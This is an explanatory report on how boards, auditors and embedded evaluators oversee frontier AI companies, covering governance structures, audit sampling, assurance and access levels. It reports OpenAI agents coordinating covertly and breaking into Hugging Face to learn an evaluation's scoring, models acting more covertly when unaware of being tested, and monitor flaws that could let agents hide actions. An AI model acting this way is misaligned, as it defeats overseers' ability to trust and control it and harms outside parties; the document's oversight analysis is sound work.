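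Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its governance structure now has to work under pressure from public investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus creates two special shares. One gives the seven founders together 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and the other lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that this majority is four of the seven seats and that the founders effectively choose the other three.

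The trust has no direct power over a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot even dismiss the chief executive, because it acts only by choosing directors. If an auditor reported the broken filter ten days before a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them. Replacing them in ten days might be legally possible, but the new directors would still have to understand the finding and vote. The trust is more likely to make a difference years earlier, by choosing directors who take such findings seriously.

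An earlier October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework had the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, so directors had a chance to object, but the procedure did not require their approval.

The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and shareholders with voting rights approve by a majority vote, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a safety delay the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". Many of them would have a lot of money at stake, since each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. But because all seven founders must agree, any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees.

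thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus the same way and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general and not for AI safety in particular. That makes it more important whom Anthropic appoints to the board committee under the accord, because the trustees may lack the time or knowledge to judge an auditor's technical findings themselves.

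### What a controlling shareholder does to a committee

Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes is much larger than his share of its stock, because his shares carry ten votes each and those sold to the public carry one. He is also chief executive and chairman of the board. If a committee of independent directors receives a bad audit report and asks for a delay, Zuckerberg can refuse as chief executive. The full board can overrule him, but he can then use his votes as a shareholder to replace the directors who did so.

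Zuckerberg rarely needs to remove a director, because every director knows that he can. A director with no recent job at Meta and no large consulting fees from it can count as independent under stock exchange rules and still depend on Zuckerberg for the seat. A committee may therefore be independent of every manager except Zuckerberg. The one partial exception at Meta is its privacy committee, whose members are protected from dismissal by a federal order.

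Directors of a controlled company still have some power. They owe their duties to the company and all of its shareholders, so Zuckerberg cannot lawfully order them to ignore a danger. They can also resign and say why, which would alarm investors and regulators. But resigning ends a director's influence on the board, so threatening it would probably not help with a smaller problem, such as a filter that was off in three tests.

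Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. He is its chief executive, and filings from before the listing show him with almost four-fifths of the votes. He also has a record of disputes over the independence of directors at his companies. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, partly because she found that the directors who had approved it were too close to him. Two weeks later, Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancellation had been the wrong remedy.

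Page and Brin together control the votes at Alphabet and sit on its board, but neither is chief executive. A board committee could therefore overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without necessarily opposing the people who elect its members. In 2025, Alphabet settled a shareholder suit over its directors' handling of antitrust risks by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. That committee could take on the role in the accord, although Alphabet has not announced that it will.

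### What Delaware law expects of directors who have received a warning

Five of the six companies are Delaware corporations, whose shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company. This duty takes its name from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Delaware's supreme court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), under which a shareholder must show one of two failures:

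1. The directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them.
2. They had a system and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warning signs, which lawyers call red flags.

In both cases the shareholder must also show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case in which such a claim survived. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak caused by contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes did not record anyone telling the directors about those reports. A lower court dismissed the suit because managers had a food safety programme. The supreme court reversed, holding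 that the board itself had to try to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

A court could see AI safety at OpenAI or Anthropic in the same way, since AI models are nearly their whole business. The argument is weaker for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The accord burdens directors but also protects them, because a board that forms the committee it describes and receives reports from that committee will have a good defense against a claim like the one in *Marchand*.

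Most Caremark suits fail before trial, partly because bad faith is hard to prove. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder normally has to convince the court that at least half of the board could not judge the claim fairly. Plaintiffs must do this before they can question witnesses or search internal emails, so they rely mostly on minutes and board papers, which shareholders can request by law. In 2025 Delaware narrowed which records they can get.

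Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to enter its customers' systems, shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law and the alleged lapses did not amount to bad faith. The accord is not law, so directors who ignore a breach of it could use the same defence. They would face a much greater risk of liability if the auditor reported that the company was violating a statute.

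A written report mainly prevents directors from claiming that nobody told them about a problem. Suppose the committee's minutes record that it received the finding about the filter, and three months later a model gets out through the same gap. A shareholder who sues does not have to infer what the directors knew from circumstances, and can concentrate on what they did next. If the minutes show that they ordered a repair and asked for a new sample, the suit will probably fail even if the repair was poor, because a poor response is not bad faith. If the same finding appears in three reports in a row and the minutes record no response, the shareholder has a real case.

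Board records helped the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed the suit to proceed, citing evidence that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

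The threat of such a suit also gives directors a reason to want a vague report. A committee might ask to hear the findings orally, or have its lawyers commission the audit and then claim that the report is confidential legal advice. An auditor who insists on putting each defect and its date in writing makes it harder to keep the findings oral.

The suits also do little for outsiders. Hugging Face could bring one over the break-in only if it owned shares in the company whose directors had failed, and any damages would go to that company.

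SpaceX's directors face less risk of being sued than directors of the other five companies. Under a 2025 Texas law, a shareholder who sues the directors of a listed company must generally prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Companies may also require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3 percent of the shares, before bringing such a suit. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3 percent, only Musk and a few very large investors could sue the board for ignoring a report.

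## What would an auditor of AI safety controls test?

A board committee can act on an audit report only if it names a control, a period and a failure, and an auditor can be that specific only about things they have tested. AI safety controls have no standard audit procedure yet. The nearest model is PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors follow when they examine a company's financial controls. Most of its steps would work equally well for controls that have nothing to do with money, such as these:

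- Access approval. Nobody may open a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, until a second authorised employee approves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.
- Incident escalation. An engineer who sees an alarm must report it to the head of safety within an hour.
- Release sign-off. A named officer must read the evaluation results and sign a form before customers get the model.

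### The claim and the criterion

The auditor first asks what could go wrong, then picks the controls that matter most for preventing it. At an AI company, someone could steal the weights, or a model could break into an outside system during a test. If two controls guard against the same failure, testing one is usually enough, unless the company intends them to back each other up. AI companies often do, because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes.

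Next, the auditor turns the company's claim into something that a test could contradict. "We protect our weights" is too vague to test, but "From July to September, a second authorised employee approved every access to the weights before it began" specifies the events, the period and the rule. Claims about escalation need the same precision. If the policy tells staff to report "serious" incidents "promptly", one auditor may accept a two-day delay and another may not, and both will be able to defend their conclusions.

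An auditor judges controls against a rule called the criterion. Financial auditors must use the same recognised framework that managers used for their own assessment of the controls. Several frameworks could serve this purpose for AI, but all have large gaps.

### Would the control work if people followed it?

A test of design checks whether a control would work if competent people operated it exactly as written. The usual method is a walkthrough. The auditor follows one access request from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks the people at each step what they think the rules require.

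The auditor might find that an engineer with two accounts can approve their own requests, or that approvals never expire, so someone who changed teams in March can still open the model's weights in September. An escalation rule is badly designed if it alerts only the engineer running the test, who wants to finish it, and release sign-off is badly designed if the chief executive can release a model without the signature. Auditors call this last flaw management override, and the PCAOB expects them to look for controls against it.

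The accord's words "as intended" may not require a test of design. If they don't, a company whose engineers can approve their own requests could pass the audit. The board committee can prevent this by requiring a test of design in the auditor's contract.

### Did people follow it?

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence for tests of operation, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the records, and independently repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough on its own. To test the escalation rule, an auditor could interview engineers, watch them during a test, and compare the times of past alarms with those of the reports that followed. Better still, the auditor could trigger a harmless alarm without warning and measure how long the report takes.

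The auditor also checks that the people operating the control have the authority and competence to do so. An approval provides little protection if the approver can't tell a normal request from an unusual one.

The internal team that the accord requires will do similar tests, and the auditor can use some of its results. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor can rely more on the team the more competent and objective it is, but should never rely on people with little objectivity, however skilled they are. The auditor should also do more of the work personally as the risk rises. An auditor following these rules might accept the internal team's check of escalation times but personally test access to the weights.

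A company releases only a few major models a year, so the auditor can examine every release sign-off. Checking every access to model weights is less practical, because software and staff may open them thousands of times a day.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company's log for the period holds 1.2 million access events. The auditor draws 60 at random, looks up the approval for each, and finds that none is missing.

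If a share *p* of all logged events lacks approval, the chance that one random event has it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 60 have it is (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that the clean sample leaves reasonably plausible. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

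The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 4.9 percent, or some 58,000 of the 1.2 million events. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't show that. Larger samples bring the bound down slowly:

| Events sampled, none lacking approval | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unapproved events that could remain among 1.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | 58,000 |
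| 300 | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7,200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,200 |

The rates for samples of 300 and 500 events match the standard table for auditors that McGraw Hill reproduces. The auditor needs about 2,995 sampled events, all of them approved, to support a claim that fewer than one event in 1,000 lacks approval.

If even one of the 60 events lacks approval, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 percent. For the network filter that was off in 3 of 40 sampled tests (7.5 percent), the same method gives an upper bound of about 18 percent.

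A sample of 60 with no failures would satisfy many financial auditors. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, suggests that an auditor who relies mainly on the sample might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent or less. A missing approval rarely does much damage in finance, because most payments without one are genuine. A missing approval for access to weights will usually be harmless too, but even one theft of the weights cannot be undone. If 120 of the 1.2 million events were unapproved copying by a thief, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than 99 percent of the time, and a sample of 2,995 would still miss all of them about three times in four.

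A computer can match all 1.2 million events against the list of approvals, so the auditor needs samples only for questions that take human judgement, such as whether the stated reason for a request was believable.

### Events that nobody logged

Neither sample covers unlogged events, because the auditor drew both from the log. The upper bound of 4.9 percent applies only to the 1.2 million events in the log, and the number of events outside it is unknown. Even a check of every logged event would miss an engineer who copied the weights through a maintenance account that keeps no log.

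Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales, which they can't find by sampling a company's books. The PCAOB suggests starting from a source that would include those sales, such as shipping documents, and checking whether each shipment appears in the books as a sale. An auditor of access to weights could start from the storage system's record of large file transfers, or from network traffic, and look for each transfer in the access log. For the network filter, the auditor could get the list of tests from the system that assigns computer time instead of from the safety team.

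This works only if the second source is independent of the first. An administrator who can edit both can hide an event by deleting it from each. The auditor can also open a file, with permission, and check whether the log records it. This test would reveal a broken logger, but not a way around the logger that the auditor doesn't know about.

### Exceptions and remedies

Auditors call a departure from the control an exception or deviation. A control can have a few exceptions and still count as effective, so the auditor has to judge what each one means. Suppose two accesses lacked approval. In one, the approver was asleep and the engineer had to repair a crashed server. In the other, someone entered a false reason and deleted the request afterwards. The second calls for a much wider search, because a person who hid one access may have hidden others. When the company can't produce an approval,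 the auditor has to ask whether the conclusion would change if that approval had never existed, and look for other evidence if it would.

The auditor judges a defect's severity by how likely the control is to fail again and how much damage a failure could do. Several small defects can add up to a serious one. Another control can make up for a defect, but only if it is precise enough to stop the failure that the defect allows. For example, an alarm for transfers above one terabyte doesn't make up for missing approvals if the model weights fit into half a terabyte.

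A useful finding on the two accesses would include their dates, the rule they broke, the likely cause and what could have happened as a result. It would also recommend a remedy, such as software that blocks access to the weights without an approval, with a second approver on call at night. The company makes the repair, and the auditor tests the new control once it has run long enough to produce evidence. If engineers install a control on 20 January, the auditor will have few records to examine by the end of the month.

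Sometimes a company refuses to give the auditor access. A financial auditor who can't examine necessary evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. This rule would be valuable under the accord, which gives auditors no right to see anything. An auditor who adopted it could tell the committee that managers had refused access to the logs, and the committee would get no clean opinion until the managers provided them.

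### The four assurance levels

An auditor who spends three weeks reading a company's policies can reach the same favourable conclusion as one who spends a year checking its servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence each conclusion deserves. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on company statements | Scope | Feasible |
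| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Sending inputs to several versions of a model and reading the outputs; a few internal documents | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | One system and the decisions about it | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Moderate; the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes no deliberate deception | One or more systems and wider company practices | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
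| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any relevant person or decision; continuous monitoring | Low; the auditor verifies all important claims | The whole company | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also checks on the chips themselves, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Minimal; the methods should expose deliberate deception | The whole company, including its hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

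Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the six signatories, so the cost of the auditor's time is a weak reason for any of them to stop at AAL-1.

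The level of an audit determines which of the tests above the auditor can do. At AAL-1, the auditor could read the rule on access approvals and interview the person in charge, but probably wouldn't see the log. An AAL-2 auditor could draw the 60 events and ask about past incidents, but would assume that the sampled areas are typical of the rest. At AAL-3, the auditor could realistically look for large undeclared projects through compute accounting, which means adding up the work done by all the company's chips and checking that the declared training runs and tests account for it. Any large remainder needs an explanation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this accounting is technically hard.

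A high level isn't a good mark for the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

The levels are a proposal, and the accord doesn't mention them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or promote auditing, and may benefit if companies buy more audits. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on research that may not succeed. The scale also combines several things that can vary independently. For example, a company might open one model completely but refuse all interviews. A report should therefore describe the access as well as state a level.

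The first constraint for the accord is how long an audit takes. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company that hires its auditor at the end of December can't have the report ready for a committee meeting in January.

### Why audit the company and not only the model

An audit can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

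- The auditor examines the wrong model. A company runs many at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known model may also be the best controlled.
- The settings change. A company can give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter, and the audited version is then no longer the one in use.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation, yet help with it when software divides the task into harmless-looking steps.
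- The auditor checks the front door only. A company may protect its public service well and its training servers badly. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

They therefore want auditors to look at the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face supports their view, because it happened during an internal test, which an audit limited to released products wouldn't have covered.

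The drawback is that an auditor with a fixed number of days can examine a few things closely or many things superficially. It is also harder to reach a precise conclusion about a whole company than about a filter. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components as long as the report explains how the component fits into the rest of the company. That seems a sensible compromise for a first year, provided the committee knows which parts nobody has examined.

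Financial auditors already have to assess whether top managers take controls seriously and whether the audit committee understands its job. They treat ineffective oversight by the committee as a sign of a material weakness. An auditor of AI safety controls who did the same would have to judge the directors who receive the audit report.

### When a conclusion expires

Auditors usually state the date or period that their conclusion covers, but readers tend to remember only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and who can use it. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor has checked again.

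How often the auditor tests something would depend on how fast it changes. Decision-making and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review. Model behaviour and settings can change at any moment, so only automatic monitoring can keep up.

In the access example, the conclusion about July to September could stop applying as soon as the company moves the weights to a new storage system. The approval rule may be the same, but the auditor hasn't tested whether the new system enforces it.

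It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit. If every update does, the company will never have a valid audit, but if only a new flagship model does, a dangerous change of settings can go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on a threshold. The company also knows about most changes before the auditor does, so the contract would have to require the company to report them.

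### Which criteria are available

Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that was both generally accepted and detailed enough to audit against. An auditor hired under the accord will probably have to combine several sources:

| Criterion | What an auditor can check | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's safety framework | Whether the company ran the evaluations and applied the safeguards it promised | Risks the company left out, and whether its thresholds are strict enough |
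| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has an orderly process for managing AI risks | Limits on dangerous capabilities, and a required strength for safeguards |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Controls over a service and its customers' data, plus technical tests of AI agents | Much of what happens before release, including training and internal tests |
| Minimum standards under the accord | Unknown; due by 31 January 2027 | Unknown |

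A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. It is the most relevant of the four because it deals with the dangers that the accord mentions, but the company writes it and can rewrite it. In a comparison that included the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Brundage and colleagues judged that such policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence. Unintended behaviour includes a model breaking into other systems, so the partial coverage affects the risk that the accord singles out.

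ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It applies to a hospital that buys an AI tool as well as to the company that trained the model, so it doesn't specify how well a filter must contain a frontier model. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and still had incidents to disclose in 2026. The certificate can still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that models will stay inside their test environments.

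In a SOC 2 examination, accountants assess a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters like privacy and availability. Corporate customers often demand it from software suppliers. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering that repeats the technical tests every quarter. The joint offering is the only one of the four with a fixed schedule for retesting the AI itself.

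Desai also warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. A company could obtain a clean SOC 2 report on its public service while its training servers were out of scope. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind, which gives her an interest in rules that favour accredited firms, but this warning also applies to her own product. She adds that people who test models and people who audit controls have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole AI system. A suitable team for the accord would probably need both kinds of people.

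The accord's minimum standards could fill some of these gaps. The reported milestone calls for "minimum internal standards", which may mean that each company writes its own. If the six companies agree on a common text instead, the one with the weakest controls will have a reason to keep the minimum low. A useful minimum would at least specify which events a company must log and how quickly it must report an escape.

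### A control can work and still not be enough

The hardest question for an auditor is whether a control that works as designed is good enough. Financial auditors can usually answer it. If two people must approve every payment, anyone can see which errors the rule would stop, and the mistakes it misses tend to show up later as missing money. AI safety controls are often harder to judge because they depend on a scientific question that nobody has settled.

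The monitoring system caught 80 percent of a model's simulated attempts to break out. An auditor can establish that it ran in every test and that someone answered each alarm within an hour. But nobody knows what share of real attempts it catches, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed. An auditor testing the design, meaning whether the control would prevent or detect the failure, could conclude only that it would do so some of the time.

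Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by hiring people to try to defeat the monitor, and Brundage and colleagues want them to test safeguards under strong attack. If the attackers succeed, the auditor has found a defect, but if they fail, a more inventive attacker or a more capable model might still defeat the monitor later.

Release sign-off has a similar weakness. Suppose an officer can approve a model's release only if evaluations show that it doesn't hide its actions from its developers. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the evaluations, that the results were good and that the officer read them before signing. The control would pass all these checks even if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

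Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports evidence that this happens. In an experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which sometimes remarked that it might be in a test. When they removed such remarks, the share of cases in which the model acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks in another comparison, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Apollo Research sells evaluations and wants more access for firms like itself, and o3 is an older model. But the researchers changed the reasoning themselves and saw the behaviour change in both directions, which is better evidence than a correlation.

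A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, which found signs of silent recognition in 6.5 percent of cases and written remarks in only 0.8 percent. Finding the silent cases requires access to the model's internal activity while it runs. An AAL-1 auditor, who mostly sees what the model writes, can confirm that the model passed its evaluations but is unlikely to find out whether it recognised them as tests.

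## What access have outside assessors been given, and what have they found?

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For GPT-5 in 2025, several organisations ran their own tests on early versions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some tested the model with its safeguards switched off, and some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined payment. The assessors signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Their advice sometimes changed OpenAI's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, outside reviewers criticised how it estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, and OpenAI revised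 the procedure. This work mostly tested what the models could do and rarely examined how the company behaved.

### Three levels of access

Assessors have often had little time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of access and match each to a standard the code mentions.

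| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough | Standard in the EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
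| AL3 | White-box: a full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Suppose a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2 percent of the time. A black-box evaluator who asks the question 20 times has a 67 percent chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and may then conclude that the model doesn't know it. A grey-box evaluator can see the 2 percent probability directly.

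More access also creates risks for the company. An outsider who sees those probabilities can use them to work out parts of the model's design, and one who can retrain the model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, document rooms and escorts.

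These levels describe what an evaluator can access, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The access levels also apply to tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. An evaluator at AL3 could retrain the model but might never see the log that records when an engineer switched off the network filter.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, and that such risks may depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research was hoping to get work as an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

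METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried to examine whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant, then published a joint report after the participants had approved the non-public information in it.

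### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They started with two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

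METR published the results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed their reason to break in.

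Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. One investigator also admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

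These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A computer can count messages reliably, but deciding why 700 agents attacked a company takes judgement, and the investigators had to rely partly on AI systems to make that judgement. The finding about the scoring is therefore a reasonable first interpretation that a longer investigation might overturn.

The three also looked at only one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state's allegation is roughly right, the investigators saw only a small part of the problem.

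### A pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research also tested a safety control at OpenAI that summer, the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

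The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions. In financial auditing terms, this was mainly a test of design. It showed that the monitor could miss things even when it was running properly, which is more useful than confirming that it was switched on.

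OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the patches. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the exercise, and the researchers assessed it as it stood up to 21 July. Parts of their conclusion were therefore probably out of date when they published it on 22 October.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed something as minor as a server's name or the most serious finding. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

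### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* lists the tasks he had in mind: making sure that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing whether models are aligned. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI on the same day.

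An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Amodei and Altman promised more access than their companies agreed to in the accord they signed 17 days later.

Both companies then had to agree terms with evaluators, which was harder. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since the amount of computing that went into a model, for example, may be both a trade secret and part of the evidence on how dangerous the model is.

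### What Anthropic did

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

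Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would be able to watch training, follow decisions about models and speak directly to employees, but that many details were still open, including what evaluators could see and how they would report. A month later, Anthropic had given METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Accenture was still among the evaluators with more limited rights.

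Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, although banks can't choose their inspectors as Anthropic chose METR.

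Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can dispute these publicly. METR has similar publication rights, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices.

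The first test of these terms came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If AI does most of that work, models may improve faster than anyone can check them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* describes concern in the field over a recent report, apparently this one, that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly.

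METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment, which seems much broader than the categories it had described three weeks earlier.

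METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used its right to redact evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on what was redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike readers of the report on the summer pilot at OpenAI. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second opinion would help most with this evidence, but outsiders can't see it and have to trust METR's judgement.

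Outsiders have also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has done several of these reviews, including one in 2025 of a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, published a pilot review of a later report. As of mid-October, it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report.

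A reviewer of a risk report starts from the company's own argument, so they can spot weak reasoning but are poorly placed to find incidents the company left out. METR's six people at Anthropic are better placed to find such incidents because they can hear about them from staff.

### OpenAI's four pilots

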